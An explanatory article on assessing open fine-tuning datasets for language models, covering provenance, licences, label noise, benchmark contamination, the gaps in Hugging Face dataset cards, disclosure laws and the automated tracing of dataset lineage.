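# Judging the Provenance and Quality of Open Fine-Tuning Datasets

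## What open fine-tuning datasets are and what can be wrong with them

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a paragraph but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add that behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller collection of examples. An open fine-tuning dataset is such a collection that anyone can download. Most are on a dataset hub, a website that hosts datasets for public download. The hub is usually Hugging Face, which also hosts models and small demonstration apps.

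*OpenDataArena* (2025), a Shanghai team's platform for comparing such datasets, covers about 120 of the better-known ones from early 2023 to autumn 2025, which together hold more than 40 million examples. Mathematics (34%) and programming (31%) are the largest groups, followed by general conversation (21%) and science (14%).

### Two kinds of training, two kinds of record

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on an instruction dataset, which pairs example prompts with the answers the model should give. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer, training adjusts the model to make that token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, described the aim in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023): "We're trying to show the model how to behave."

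Here is an invented record with the four fields of Dolly, the dataset Ghodsi was talking about, which TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* catalogue page describes:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| category | closed question answering |
| context | The harbour lighthouse opened in 1871 and went dark in 1958. |
| instruction | When did the lighthouse open? |
| response | It opened in 1871. |

Preference training needs a different record. A preference dataset holds prompts with two or more answers each, and a note of which answer a judge thought better. The usual field names, as on a Hugging Face card for one such dataset, are "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". Again with invented content:

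| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| prompt | How can I tell whether an egg is still fresh? |
| chosen | Put it in cold water. A fresh egg lies flat on the bottom, an old one floats. |
| rejected | Look at the date on the box. |

The record contains the verdict but not the reason for it. In the classic method, a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits the verdicts. If the chosen answer scores s₁ and the rejected one s₂, the reward model's probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score high. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

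To turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, OpenAI had its labelers both write demonstrations of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs, according to a passage quoted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023).

Neither procedure checks whether the data is correct. If the response above read 1817, SFT would also make 1817 more probable. If the judge clicked the wrong egg answer, the reward model would learn to score that answer higher. Such faults are called label noise, which means answers or preference judgements that someone recorded wrongly or that other competent judges would reverse.

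### Where the records come from

The most obvious way to make an instruction dataset is to ask people to write it. Databricks did this with Dolly in March and April 2023. About 5,000 employees took part, according to Willison's *Free Dolly*. They wrote 15,014 records in categories such as brainstorming, summarisation and question answering, and based some of the records on Wikipedia passages.

Logs of real conversations are another source. ShareGPT is named after a service that ChatGPT users shared their chats through, which other people then collected. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of widely used fine-tuning data, lists it at 77,000 dialogues, most of them several turns long. Real users typed the questions, but ChatGPT generated the answers.

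A developer can also collect answers directly from a stronger model, without a human conversation. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher model. The best-known early case is Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with 175 instruction-and-answer pairs that people had written. They gave these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples, prompted it to write more instructions of the same kind, and had it answer them. This produced 52,000 unique instructions with answers for less than $500 in fees. The low price largely explains why teacher models became so common, given that it took the labour of 5,000 employees to produce less than a third as many records.

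Many recent datasets are built from existing ones. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting old questions to make them harder, having a new teacher model write out step-by-step reasoning for them, and fusing separate problems into one. Developers may also generate many answers to an old question and keep only those that pass some check. NuminaMath, a large set of competition-style mathematics problems with worked solutions, draws partly on two older collections, MATH and GSM8K, and at least a dozen later datasets draw on NuminaMath.

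Finally, developers merge existing datasets into larger ones. OpenHermes-2.5, released in 2023 by a developer known as Teknium, is a general-purpose compilation of mostly model-written data. Li and colleagues count 615,000 records in it. The Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its openly documented models, has 939,000.

Preference datasets also differ in who does the judging. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, human workers picked the better of two model replies about 161,000 times, by Mahari and colleagues' count. In UltraFeedback, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 rated the answers, so the labels are a teacher model's output, just as Alpaca's answers are.

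Datasets often combine these routes, and data made entirely from scratch has become rare. Li and colleagues describe such data as "rare" and *OpenDataArena* describes it as "scarce", but both papers come from overlapping groups at the same laboratory, so they hardly count as two independent findings. A dataset's lineage is the record of which earlier datasets it was built from. Li and colleagues drew a lineage graph that traced 83 prominent datasets back to a network of 430, which shows the scale of reuse. A dataset's sources are upstream of it, and any dataset, model or application later built on it is downstream. A mistake in an upstream dataset can travel downstream with the records, and the person who downloads the last dataset in the chain may never have heard of the one where the mistake began.

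### Five questions a user may be asking

Someone who asks whether a dataset is any good could mean at least five things.

1. Do I know where it came from? This is a question about provenance: where the data came from, who or what made it, how it changed on the way, and under what terms its makers released it. Lineage is one part of this.
2. May I use it? The answer depends on the dataset's own licence, on the licences of anything upstream, and possibly on the terms that the owner of the teacher model sets.
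3. Is the content correct? For an instruction dataset this means answers that are true and fit their prompts. For a preference dataset it means verdicts that other competent judges would share.
4. Does it contain test questions? Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Contamination is the presence of those questions, exact or reworded, in training data, and it lets a model score well by having seen the test.
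5. Will it improve my model? The direct way to find out is train-and-test evaluation: fine-tune a fixed base model on the dataset and use its benchmark scores as a measure of the data.

Alpaca shows that a dataset can be well documented and still restricted in use. The Stanford group that released it named the seed examples, the method, the teacher model, the number of records and the cost. On the same page, the group prohibited commercial use for three reasons: Meta had licensed the underlying LLaMA model for non-commercial purposes only, OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. Only the OpenAI terms apply to the data itself. A company that trained a different base model on the 52,000 records would avoid the LLaMA licence but still face OpenAI's restriction.

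The Dolly dataset has a clear origin and licence, but some of its records have been faulty. Databricks' own staff wrote it, and its Creative Commons licence permits any use, academic or commercial, provided that users give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The change log of Databricks' repository on Hugging Face includes a later fix that removed records in which the response was identical to the instruction. In its description of the Dolly model it hosts, Microsoft also warns that the data "may contain typos and factual errors" (Microsoft's *databricks dolly v2 12b*).

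Finding out whether a dataset's records are correct requires reading them, because the answers of a model trained on them are only weak evidence. The Alpaca model, for example, gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was only until 1974. The error may have come from the 52,000 fine-tuning records or from the earlier pretraining of LLaMA, the base model. Taori and colleagues, who built Alpaca, attribute its limitations to both.

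Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in training data, differs from other flaws because a contaminated record can be accurate. Big-Math-RL-Verified, a mathematics dataset, draws directly on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, and its sources are documented well enough for an automated search to find the overlap. This may not matter to users who never report an Omni-MATH score, and hard problems with correct answers are useful for training. But if a model trained on the dataset is tested on Omni-MATH, its score no longer reliably measures how well it solves problems it hasn't seen.

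How much a dataset improves a model may depend on what the model could already do. *OpenDataArena* fine-tuned two base models on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a very large merged collection. Average mathematics scores rose by 58.5 points for Llama3.1-8B and by 37.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, yet Qwen still finished ahead, at 77.4 against 74.5. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, can also raise scores in a way that looks exactly like improvement.

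### Popularity as the default guide

Few users work through all five questions, and the size of the hub is one reason. Hugging Face's public listing stood at 1,130,423 datasets in autumn 2026. It had passed one million in May, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). (The company's own documentation gives 1.5 million and "over 500k" on a single page, so the live listing is the better figure.)

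Nobody seems to know how many of these datasets are for fine-tuning language models. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) found that, in December 2025, only about 5,000 of more than 600,000 datasets were listed under text generation, compared with 26,991 under robotics. That must be an undercount, because most datasets evidently carry no task label. Text generation was the second-largest category, and the hub has roughly fifty categories, according to a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's latest half-yearly report (杨 (2026), in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告*). Fifty categories of 5,000 datasets would make up less than half of the total.

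The hub lists datasets by what is "trending" by default, and users can re-sort them by most downloads or most likes. Each entry shows both numbers. One entry in autumn 2026 was a dataset called Fable-5.1-Max-Reasoning-Filtered-10000x, with 15,000 rows, 6,710 downloads and 494 likes. The name suggests that an Anthropic model was the teacher. Users have to read the dataset card (the README page and metadata that describe a dataset on the hub) to learn whether that is true, whether the terms allow it, what "filtered" means and whether anyone checked the answers, and the author may not have filled the card in.

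People treat popularity counts, such as downloads, likes and GitHub stars, as recommendations. Dogra (2025), in *10 Most Downloaded Hugging Face Datasets and Their Use-cases*, presents the download ranking as a list of datasets that practitioners repeatedly rely on. Researchers also use these counts to decide which datasets to study. The *OpenDataArena* team gave priority to datasets with a minimum number of likes or downloads, and Li and colleagues chose their 83 starting points by downloads, likes and citations. This is sensible, but it leaves obscure datasets unexamined, including good ones.

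Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that their tolerance for legal risk depends partly on whether other developers have already adopted a dataset, so the audit recorded download counts. In September 2023, Dolly had about 10.1 million downloads a month, Alpaca had 100,000, and ShareGPT had fewer than 1,000. Part of that ten-thousandfold difference may come from what the hub counts as a download and which of several copies people fetched.

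## Dataset cards and what they leave out

A dataset card should document who made the records, from what sources and under which terms, and any faults the makers know of. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides what the card contains. Several groups have proposed formats to make such documents more complete.

### What the formats cover

Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of characteristics with each component. A dataset's makers answer questions in prose, which Mahari and colleagues summarise as covering motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. A full datasheet for an instruction dataset would explain why someone built it, how the answers were produced, which records the makers filtered out and whom to contact about an error. Gebru and colleagues wrote the questions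 before model-written answers were common, so makers have to mention the teacher model unprompted, under collection.

Google researchers Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson proposed Data Cards in 2022. The cards have a similar scope, which *MetaGAI* (2026) lists as provenance, collection, representativeness and ethics, but a different layout. Each topic starts with an overview and then gives more detail, so a manager can stop after a few lines while an engineer reads on.

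The Hugging Face card has two parts. At the top is a metadata header, a short block of labelled values such as licence, language, task and size. The hub uses these values for its search filters and the labels on the dataset's page. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the licence label, for instance, comes directly from the header. An uploader who types "mit" there gets an MIT label.

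Below the header is free text, for which Hugging Face suggests a template. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, set out the version that was current in 2023, with five sections and 17 subsections:

| Section | Subsections |
|---|---|
| Dataset Description | summary; supported tasks and leaderboards; languages |
| Dataset Structure | example records; fields; splits |
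| Dataset Creation | reason for making it; source data; annotations; personal and sensitive information |
| Considerations for Using the Data | social impact; biases; other known limitations |
| Additional Information | curators; licence; citation; contributions |

For fine-tuning data, the most important of these is probably "source data", since the teacher model and any upstream datasets belong there.

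Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, created because software can't easily use prose. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 fields from version 1.1. Ten are core fields, such as name, creator and licence, and 20 are "responsible AI" fields, such as collection, annotation and limitations. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. These platforms can work out structural facts, such as column names, from the data files, but someone who knows the dataset has to supply the rest. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

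Mahari and colleagues designed the Data Provenance Card for developers who train on hundreds of datasets and can't write a datasheet for the whole bundle. Software generates each card from their audit database. The card lists links to the paper and repositories, the creators, the licences, the text sources, and measured properties such as languages, tasks and text lengths. When a developer merges two datasets, they can append one card to the other. The combined card is accurate only if the developer keeps each dataset whole and unaltered. If they take a tenth of Alpaca and have a newer model rewrite the answers, the Alpaca entry will still describe 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003.

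### Hugging Face's cards in March 2023

The most detailed study of how people fill in dataset cards is now more than three years old. Yang and colleagues collected all 24,065 public dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a README file, but nearly half of those files were empty. The 7,433 repositories with any text in their cards made up 30.9% of the total and accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

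To measure completeness, the researchers had software search each card for the titles of the five template sections and check that some text followed. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections. Among those with no downloads, 7.9% did. (Later papers sometimes misquote the first figure as the share of top datasets that have any documentation.)

In the top 100 cards, Dataset Description took up 36.2% of the words and Dataset Structure 33.6%, while Considerations for Using the Data, the section for biases and limitations, took up 2.1%. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues treat the 2.1% as the share of cards that include this section, but a table in their appendix lists that share as 8% for Hugging Face. Where the section was present, it averaged about 98 words.

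Datasets that were well known before they had cards could equally explain the link between documentation and popularity. The template's last subsection thanked the GitHub user who had added the dataset, which suggests that volunteers imported many well-known research datasets and wrote cards for them as they did so. The data therefore doesn't establish that good documentation makes datasets popular, or that popularity is a sign of good documentation. The snapshot also predates Dolly, OpenHermes-2.5 and most other open fine-tuning datasets, so the 86.0% describes a different population from the one a user would choose among today.

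A more basic limit is that the method detects headings and text but doesn't check whether the text is true. A card with five correct headings and a false sentence under each would count as complete.

A second part of the study came closer to judging quality. Five PhD students rated 150 randomly chosen cards from 0 to 5 on seven aspects and overall. They agreed fairly well on a shared sample of 30 (an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The average scores were low:

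| Aspect | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 2.92 |
| Organisation of the card | 2.82 |
| Description of the data's structure | 2.70 |
| Comprehensiveness | 2.48 |
| Description of preprocessing | 1.21 |
| Guidance on use | 1.14 |

On the students' scale, a 1 meant minimal, vague content. Preprocessing scored 1.21, which points to a gap for users of fine-tuning data, who would look there to learn about filtering and deduplication. Comprehensiveness was most strongly linked to the overall rating, and longer cards tended to score higher on it. None of the criteria involved checking the card's description against the data.

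An older and smaller study, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023), examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. It used a yes-or-no checklist of fields based largely on *Datasheets for Datasets*. All 25 Hugging Face datasets had a description of the records, about half had an account of how the makers collected them, and two had a warning about unsuitable uses. None of the 100 datasets had a list of known errors.

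The same check found licence terms for every dataset on OpenML and the UCI repository but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the repositories' forms, saying that dataset authors supply the information the forms have fields for.

### Measurements since 2025

README files have become somewhat more common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 1,028,533 public datasets on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found a README in 71.1% of them. That figure should be compared with the 58.2% from 2023, not the 30.9%, because the study checked only that the file existed. Among Spaces, the hub's demonstration apps, 99.5% had a README, since an app won't run without the settings in its header. Hugging Face could presumably get the same result for datasets by making the file compulsory, but that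 alone wouldn't produce useful text.

Most headers are sparse. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, analysed 554,300 datasets from December 2025 and found that 12.9% had a declared task and 10.2% a declared language. *AtlasNLP* (2026) reports that language and task are missing from more than 80% of records on a hub of over 900,000 datasets. Filtering by task therefore excludes most datasets.

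Findings about the text of dataset cards depend heavily on which datasets the researchers chose. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, in which 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. These low figures don't necessarily mean that cards have become less complete since the top-100 sample, in which 86.0% had all five sections. Kapitsaki's sample includes many lower-ranked datasets, and Hugging Face has revised its template since 2023, so searches for particular headings aren't strictly comparable across years.

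In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) looked at a better-documented group of 6,481 datasets that had linked research papers as of August 2025. A language model sorted each card's content into 12 fields and assigned each a confidence level. A card's completeness score was the average across its fields, with 0 for a missing field and between 0.25 and 1 for a filled one. Cards were most complete on dataset details, structure and collection, and thin on privacy, legal matters and limitations. The score correlated only weakly with downloads (0.257) and even less with likes (0.182).

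Papers contain more information than cards do. Arda and colleagues examined 602 dataset papers, mostly by automatic extraction, which people checked for 102 of the papers. On average, the papers contained 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields, or 64%. Fewer than 25% gave the data collection period, but more than 90% discussed limitations. Compared with Kapitsaki's 6.81%, that last figure suggests that dataset makers often describe weaknesses in a paper but not on the card, and people who download the dataset may never open the paper. The two samples differ, and many fine-tuning datasets have no paper.

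These studies all cover datasets in general and don't report results separately for instruction or preference datasets, so the figures are a rough guide to what a user of fine-tuning data will find.

### What a card cannot establish

A dataset's author writes its card, and usually nobody checks it. Hugging Face doesn't compare the description with the files before publishing them. A card is evidence of what the author was willing to state, which may be mistaken, out of date or dishonest.

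Completeness scores don't remove this problem. *TEDI* (2025), for example, is a careful checklist for comparing documentation, with questions such as whether a document mentions training for annotators or compliance with upstream licences. A document can satisfy both questions with two sentences. The field counts above have the same limitation.

A filled field may also be easy to misread. Nearly every dataset on Hugging Face has a region label, which Wilson and colleagues explain is the region of the server, not the place the data came from. Of the datasets they studied, 552,713 are labeled as in the United States and 316 as in the European Union. In Croissant, the "publisher" field was so ambiguous that Arda and colleagues' annotators agreed on it slightly less often than chance would predict. Some took it to mean the website hosting the data, others the venue of the paper or the authors'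 employer.

Automatic card-writing will make this worse in one respect. When Arda and colleagues had a language model fill in the 30 fields from papers, human checkers rated 83.4% of its entries fully correct, which makes its output a fair first draft. Zhang and colleagues' system fills empty fields with entries based on the cards of similar datasets or models. In one of their examples, it supplied a model's MIT licence this way. They mark such entries as enriched, but if someone copied the text without the mark, readers would see a complete card with a guess in the licence field.

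Authors can also only document what they know. Someone who merges ten datasets may copy each one's description in good faith, including its errors, and a lineage reconstructed from cards can contain the same errors.

A detailed card is still much better than an empty one, because it gives the user specific claims to test. Users can check some claims, such as the number of records, against the data files, and others against outside sources, such as an upstream dataset's own page. For claims about what people did while making the data, users usually have only the maker's word.

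### Reading Dolly's card

Dolly is a good example because it was widely downloaded and Databricks wrote a fuller card for it than most datasets have. The card covers most of the topics in the five-section template, though it doesn't follow the template exactly.

| Part of the card | What Databricks states | What a user can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Header | English; 10,000 to 100,000 records; question answering and summarisation | All of it, from the file. The task list is too short, since the records also include brainstorming and creative writing |
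| Authors | Databricks employees wrote the prompts and responses, in eight categories | The categories, by counting labels. Not the authorship |
| Outside sources | Wikipedia only, and only for some categories | Whether the reference passages match Wikipedia |
| Use of AI | Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI | Nothing conclusive |
| Personal data | None that Databricks knows of, beyond public information | A search can find email addresses or phone numbers, but can't prove there are none |
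| Limitations | Wikipedia's errors and biases; some writers not native speakers of English; topics that reflect the company's workforce | Partly, by reading a sample |
| Licence | Creative Commons, with attribution and share-alike conditions | Whether those terms fit Wikipedia's |

The instruction not to use generative AI matters most, because Dolly's main attraction was that people had written it. A company that avoids Alpaca because of OpenAI's terms might choose Dolly for this reason. But the card establishes only what Databricks told its staff to do. Databricks's announcement of the dataset described a contest with a large award for the top 20 contributors, which gave people a reason to write quickly. There's no evidence that anyone cheated, but a user has no good way to find out. Software that detects model-written text is unreliable on short answers, and many of Dolly's are short. Mahari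 and colleagues put the average response at 357 characters.

Their audit also lists Dolly as human-written text, with about 15,000 records in one language. The audit independently confirms the count, which anyone can repeat, but it is much weaker evidence of human authorship because the auditors presumably relied on what Databricks had published.

The card also has no report of a search for benchmark questions, no account of anyone reviewing the answers, and no estimate of how many are wrong. Partway through the project, Databricks let contributors answer questions that colleagues had written, and asked them to pick only ones they could reasonably be expected to get right. None of a record's four fields identifies the writer, so a user who finds a careless answer can't look up others by the same person. The fix that removed responses identical to their instructions, mentioned in the first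 section, is recorded in the repository's change log but not in the card.

In an afternoon, a user could count the records and categories, search for duplicates and empty answers, compare a few dozen reference passages with Wikipedia, and read 100 random responses for errors. The card doesn't include an error rate, but the user could make a rough estimate from those 100 responses. If five were wrong, the error rate in the whole dataset would probably be between 2% and 11%.

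### What the law requires, and of whom

Two recent laws require the makers of models and AI systems to disclose some information about their training data. Someone who only uploads a dataset has no duty under either law.

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. The EU AI Office's template for the summary covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that providers of free open-source models must also publish the summary, although they are exempt from much of the Act's technical documentation unless their models pose systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply. The template requires providers to name the largest public datasets but lets them describe smaller ones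 in general terms. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so the summary may well not name them.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a high-level description of their training data on their websites. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, any copyrighted or personal information, any cleaning or modification, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. The law also applies to a developer who fine-tunes an existing system enough to change its performance materially. A company that did this with an open dataset would need most of this information, and would have to get it from the dataset card or its own checks.

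So far, documentation on Hugging Face rarely mentions the European rules. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards, along with discussions and change logs, and found just over 1,500 records that explicitly mentioned the AI Act. The compliance statements among them were mostly about who was responsible, and some authors assigned that responsibility to downstream users.

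## Tracing which earlier datasets a dataset was built from

A dataset card usually names only the dataset's immediate sources, if it names any. To trace the dataset further back, a user has to read each source's card and the papers and repositories it links to, then do the same for the sources of those sources. OpenHermes-2.5 alone has 19 direct sources, so tracing by hand soon becomes unmanageable. Li and colleagues used language models to read these documents and drew the results as a lineage graph.

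### Datasets as nodes, inheritance as arrows

In a lineage graph, each node is a dataset, and an arrow runs from an upstream dataset to a downstream one whose makers used it. A dataset's in-degree (arrows coming in) is the number of its direct sources, and its out-degree (arrows going out) is the number of datasets that reuse it directly. A root source has no incoming arrows because the search found nothing upstream of it. Li and colleagues call these datasets roots in some passages and leaves in others.

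Each arrow has a label for the kind of reuse. The labels cover rewriting old questions, collecting new answers to them, combining sources, using old records as seeds for new ones, and copying all or part of a dataset unchanged. Only copying is sure to preserve whole records. When a dataset is documented only as "based on" another, the software either guesses the kind of reuse from context or defaults to the copying label, so that label also covers cases where the kind of reuse is unknown.

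### How the software builds the graph

The search begins with a queue of datasets chosen by the researchers and works backwards.

1. **Validation.** The software skips any dataset it has already processed and checks that the rest exist on Hugging Face. It takes the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier, as the release date.
2. **Collecting documents.** A language model reads the README and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. A second model fetches and condenses them. The software strips out clutter such as code blocks and metadata headers, which may cost it a few clues, since a script can name a source that the prose leaves out.
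3. **Extraction.** Several copies of a model read the collected text and write down four things for each source: its name, its relation to the dataset, a confidence level and the supporting evidence. Their instructions tell them to ignore datasets that the makers mention only as benchmarks or for comparison.
4. **Resolving names.** Another model merges repeated findings and matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers, which have the form owner/name.
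5. **Rejection.** The software deletes any source dated later than the dataset that supposedly used it, along with low-confidence findings that lack verifiable evidence.
6. **Recursion.** Each surviving source joins the queue. The search stops at datasets with no identifiable sources and at datasets from before 2020. People review the extractions that the models were unsure about.

A real README shows what the third and fourth steps involve. *Light R1*, the README of a project that trained a mathematics model, lists eight sources for its training questions, including OpenR1-Math-220k, LIMO, Omni-MATH and hendrycks_math. The entry for the first would look roughly like this:

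| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | open-r1/OpenR1-Math-220k |
| Relation | copying, at least of the questions |
| Confidence | high |
| Evidence | the README's sentence listing its sources |

Even this clear sentence can be misread. Omni-MATH is a benchmark, but here it is also a source, so the model has to classify datasets by the role they played and can't discard every benchmark name. The README introduces its list with "including", so there may be other sources. It also describes where the questions came from, which doesn't establish who wrote the answers.

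The date check can fail when a recorded date is wrong. The graph dates FineWeb, a huge collection of web text, to September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. With that date, the software would delete a correct arrow to FineWeb from a 2023 dataset and accept a false arrow from FineWeb to a 2022 dataset. Li and colleagues don't report what share of their arrows proved correct on inspection, or how many true ones the software missed, so an arrow is best treated as a lead to check against the quoted evidence.

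### What the graph looks like

Tracing the sources of the 83 starting datasets produced a graph of 430 nodes and 971 arrows. Almost a third of the arrows (314) lead into four very large collections: FineWeb, xP3, the Aya Collection and P3. The typical fine-tuning dataset has far fewer direct sources, though the Tülu 3 SFT mixture has 18.

Reuse is most concentrated in mathematics. The MATH dataset (hendrycks_math on Hugging Face) is a direct source for 19 other datasets, GSM8K for 14 and NuminaMath-CoT for 13. The most reused general datasets are FLAN, with seven direct descendants, and Alpaca, with six.

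Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics lineages are deep, because developers keep refining the same problems, and that general ones are wide and shallow. Their average depths support this, but the same laboratory's *OpenDataArena* report had given very different figures four months earlier:

| Domain | Average depth, December 2025 | Average depth, April 2026 | Share of datasets with no known sources, April 2026 |
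|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.18 | 2.92 | 38% |
| General | 4.83 | 1.05 | 68% |
| Code | 4.15 | 2.12 | 44% |
| Science | 3.71 | 2.82 | 48% |

Neither paper gives a formula for depth, and the two graphs have different starting points. The December graph started from 70 datasets near the top of the group's own leaderboard, which ranks datasets by train-and-test evaluation. The papers also define domains differently. In December, the mathematics graph included everything upstream of 30 mathematics datasets, whatever its subject, which came to 378 of the 411 nodes in the whole graph. In April, the researchers classified each dataset by its own subject and counted 99 as mathematics.

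Root sources may explain much of the gap. If the April averages cover every dataset and a root source has a depth of zero, leaving the root sources out would raise the averages to about 4.7 for mathematics, 3.3 for general data, 3.8 for code and 5.4 for science. Those are much closer to the December figures, except that science moves from last place to first.

Math datasets have deeper ancestry than general ones in both reports, but the difference is large in one and small in the other. The claim that general datasets have shallow ancestry holds only for the April graph, where hundreds of small sources of a few giant collections probably lower the average. The raw counts can also be unreliable. The December report lists 435 upstream nodes for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled in a graph of only 411, presumably because some datasets were counted once for each route to them.

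For someone choosing a dataset, the depth of that dataset's own chain matters more than any average. In the April graph, the Tülu 3 SFT mixture has a depth of eight and OmniThought, a reasoning dataset, has a depth of nine, and few users would follow links that far.

### The same records by two routes

When two sources of a dataset have a common ancestor, the dataset can include the same records twice. Li and colleagues checked all 83 starting datasets for such duplicates, counting records as identical only if the instruction, any extra input and the output all matched exactly. In 17 datasets, more than 1% of the records were redundant. The highest rate was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, a compilation from 2023.

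The researchers attribute this to Self-Instruct, an early collection of model-written instructions. The compilation includes Self-Instruct directly and, on their account, again through Alpaca. Anyone with the file can check the count, but the explanation looks incomplete. Alpaca's makers took only their 175 seed examples from Self-Instruct, and 175 repeated records can't make nearly half of a large compilation redundant. The repeats may be within one of the other sources, or they may have been added in a way that nobody documented.

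Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, a dataset of programming conversations, raises the same doubt. It has a redundancy rate of 19.89%, yet the researchers also list it as a root source. If it has no known ancestors, shared ancestry can't explain its repeats. The redundancy rates are therefore good evidence of duplication but weaker evidence of its cause.

Fast-Math-R1-SFT, at 5.30%, is easier to follow. Its makers used both OpenR1-Math-220k and the Light-R1 data, which the Light-R1 README confirms also draws on OpenR1-Math-220k. Li and colleagues call the Light-R1 data a superset of OpenR1, but that is probably too strong. If the Light-R1 data contained all of OpenR1 unchanged and the makers had used both in full, far more than 5% of the records would repeat, so someone must have selected a subset at some stage.

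Exact matching also misses a good deal of overlap. If two developers ask different teacher models to solve the same NuminaMath problem, the answers will differ and the records won't match, even though training a model on both datasets repeats the problem. The 5.30% is therefore a minimum if shared problems also count as overlap.

Duplication isn't always harmful, since a developer may repeat good examples on purpose. But when it is accidental, the dataset contains less distinct material than its record count suggests, and the repeated records get extra weight in training. Someone merging datasets can avoid much of this by checking whether one already contains another and removing duplicates from the merged set.

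### A dataset sampled from root sources

Li and colleagues also used the graph to build a dataset. They reasoned that derived datasets often repeat the same questions, so sampling from root sources should give more variety. They started with 212 root sources, ranked them by reuse, and removed those that were unused, covered niche subjects or were not in question-and-answer form. That left 31 datasets with about 8.7 million records. They filtered the records by length and language, then deleted repeated questions and then near-repeats, leaving 570,000 instructions.

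To measure variety, they converted each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every pair. The Vendi score summarises these comparisons as an effective number of distinct instructions. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, scaled to sum to 1. A collection of identical instructions scores 1, and one split evenly between copies of two completely unrelated questions scores 2.

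| Dataset | Records | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from root sources | 570,000 | 452.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 437.8 |
| Tülu 3 SFT mixture | 939,000 | 375.8 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133.3 |
| MiroMind-M1-SFT | 719,000 | 108.9 |

The root sample also ranked first on a second measure, the average distance of instructions from the centre of the collection. But its lead over OpenHermes-2.5 on the Vendi score is only about 3%, and OpenHermes-2.5 is a compilation of derived data. The lowest scores partly reflect subject matter, since MiroMind-M1-SFT, for instance, contains only mathematics. The researchers also deduplicated their own sample thoroughly but apparently used the other datasets as released. A fairer comparison would have used a sample from derived datasets on the same subjects, cleaned in the same way.

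The experiment measured only diversity. The researchers didn't train a model on the 570,000 instructions, so it's unknown whether their variety would produce better answers. The sample shows only that root sources can supply a broad set of questions.

### Sources that nobody disclosed

The software can find only what someone wrote down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset's makers forget or hide a source, it will be missing from the graph. The dataset may then look like a root source even though it was built from another dataset.

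Their own list of 31 root sources probably contains examples. The graph shows no ancestors for openr1_hard or nemotron_science_lf_filtered, yet their names strongly suggest a selection of difficult problems from OpenR1 and a filtered extract from one of Nvidia's Nemotron datasets. A dataset with "no known sources" is therefore not necessarily original.

Comparing records can reveal some sources that the documentation omits. If a thousand long answers in one dataset also appear word for word in an older one, they were almost certainly copied or taken from a common source, whatever is written in the dataset cards. This comparison fails if someone has rewritten the answers, but an accurate README can still reveal the link. Datasets that are both rewritten and undocumented are the hardest to trace.

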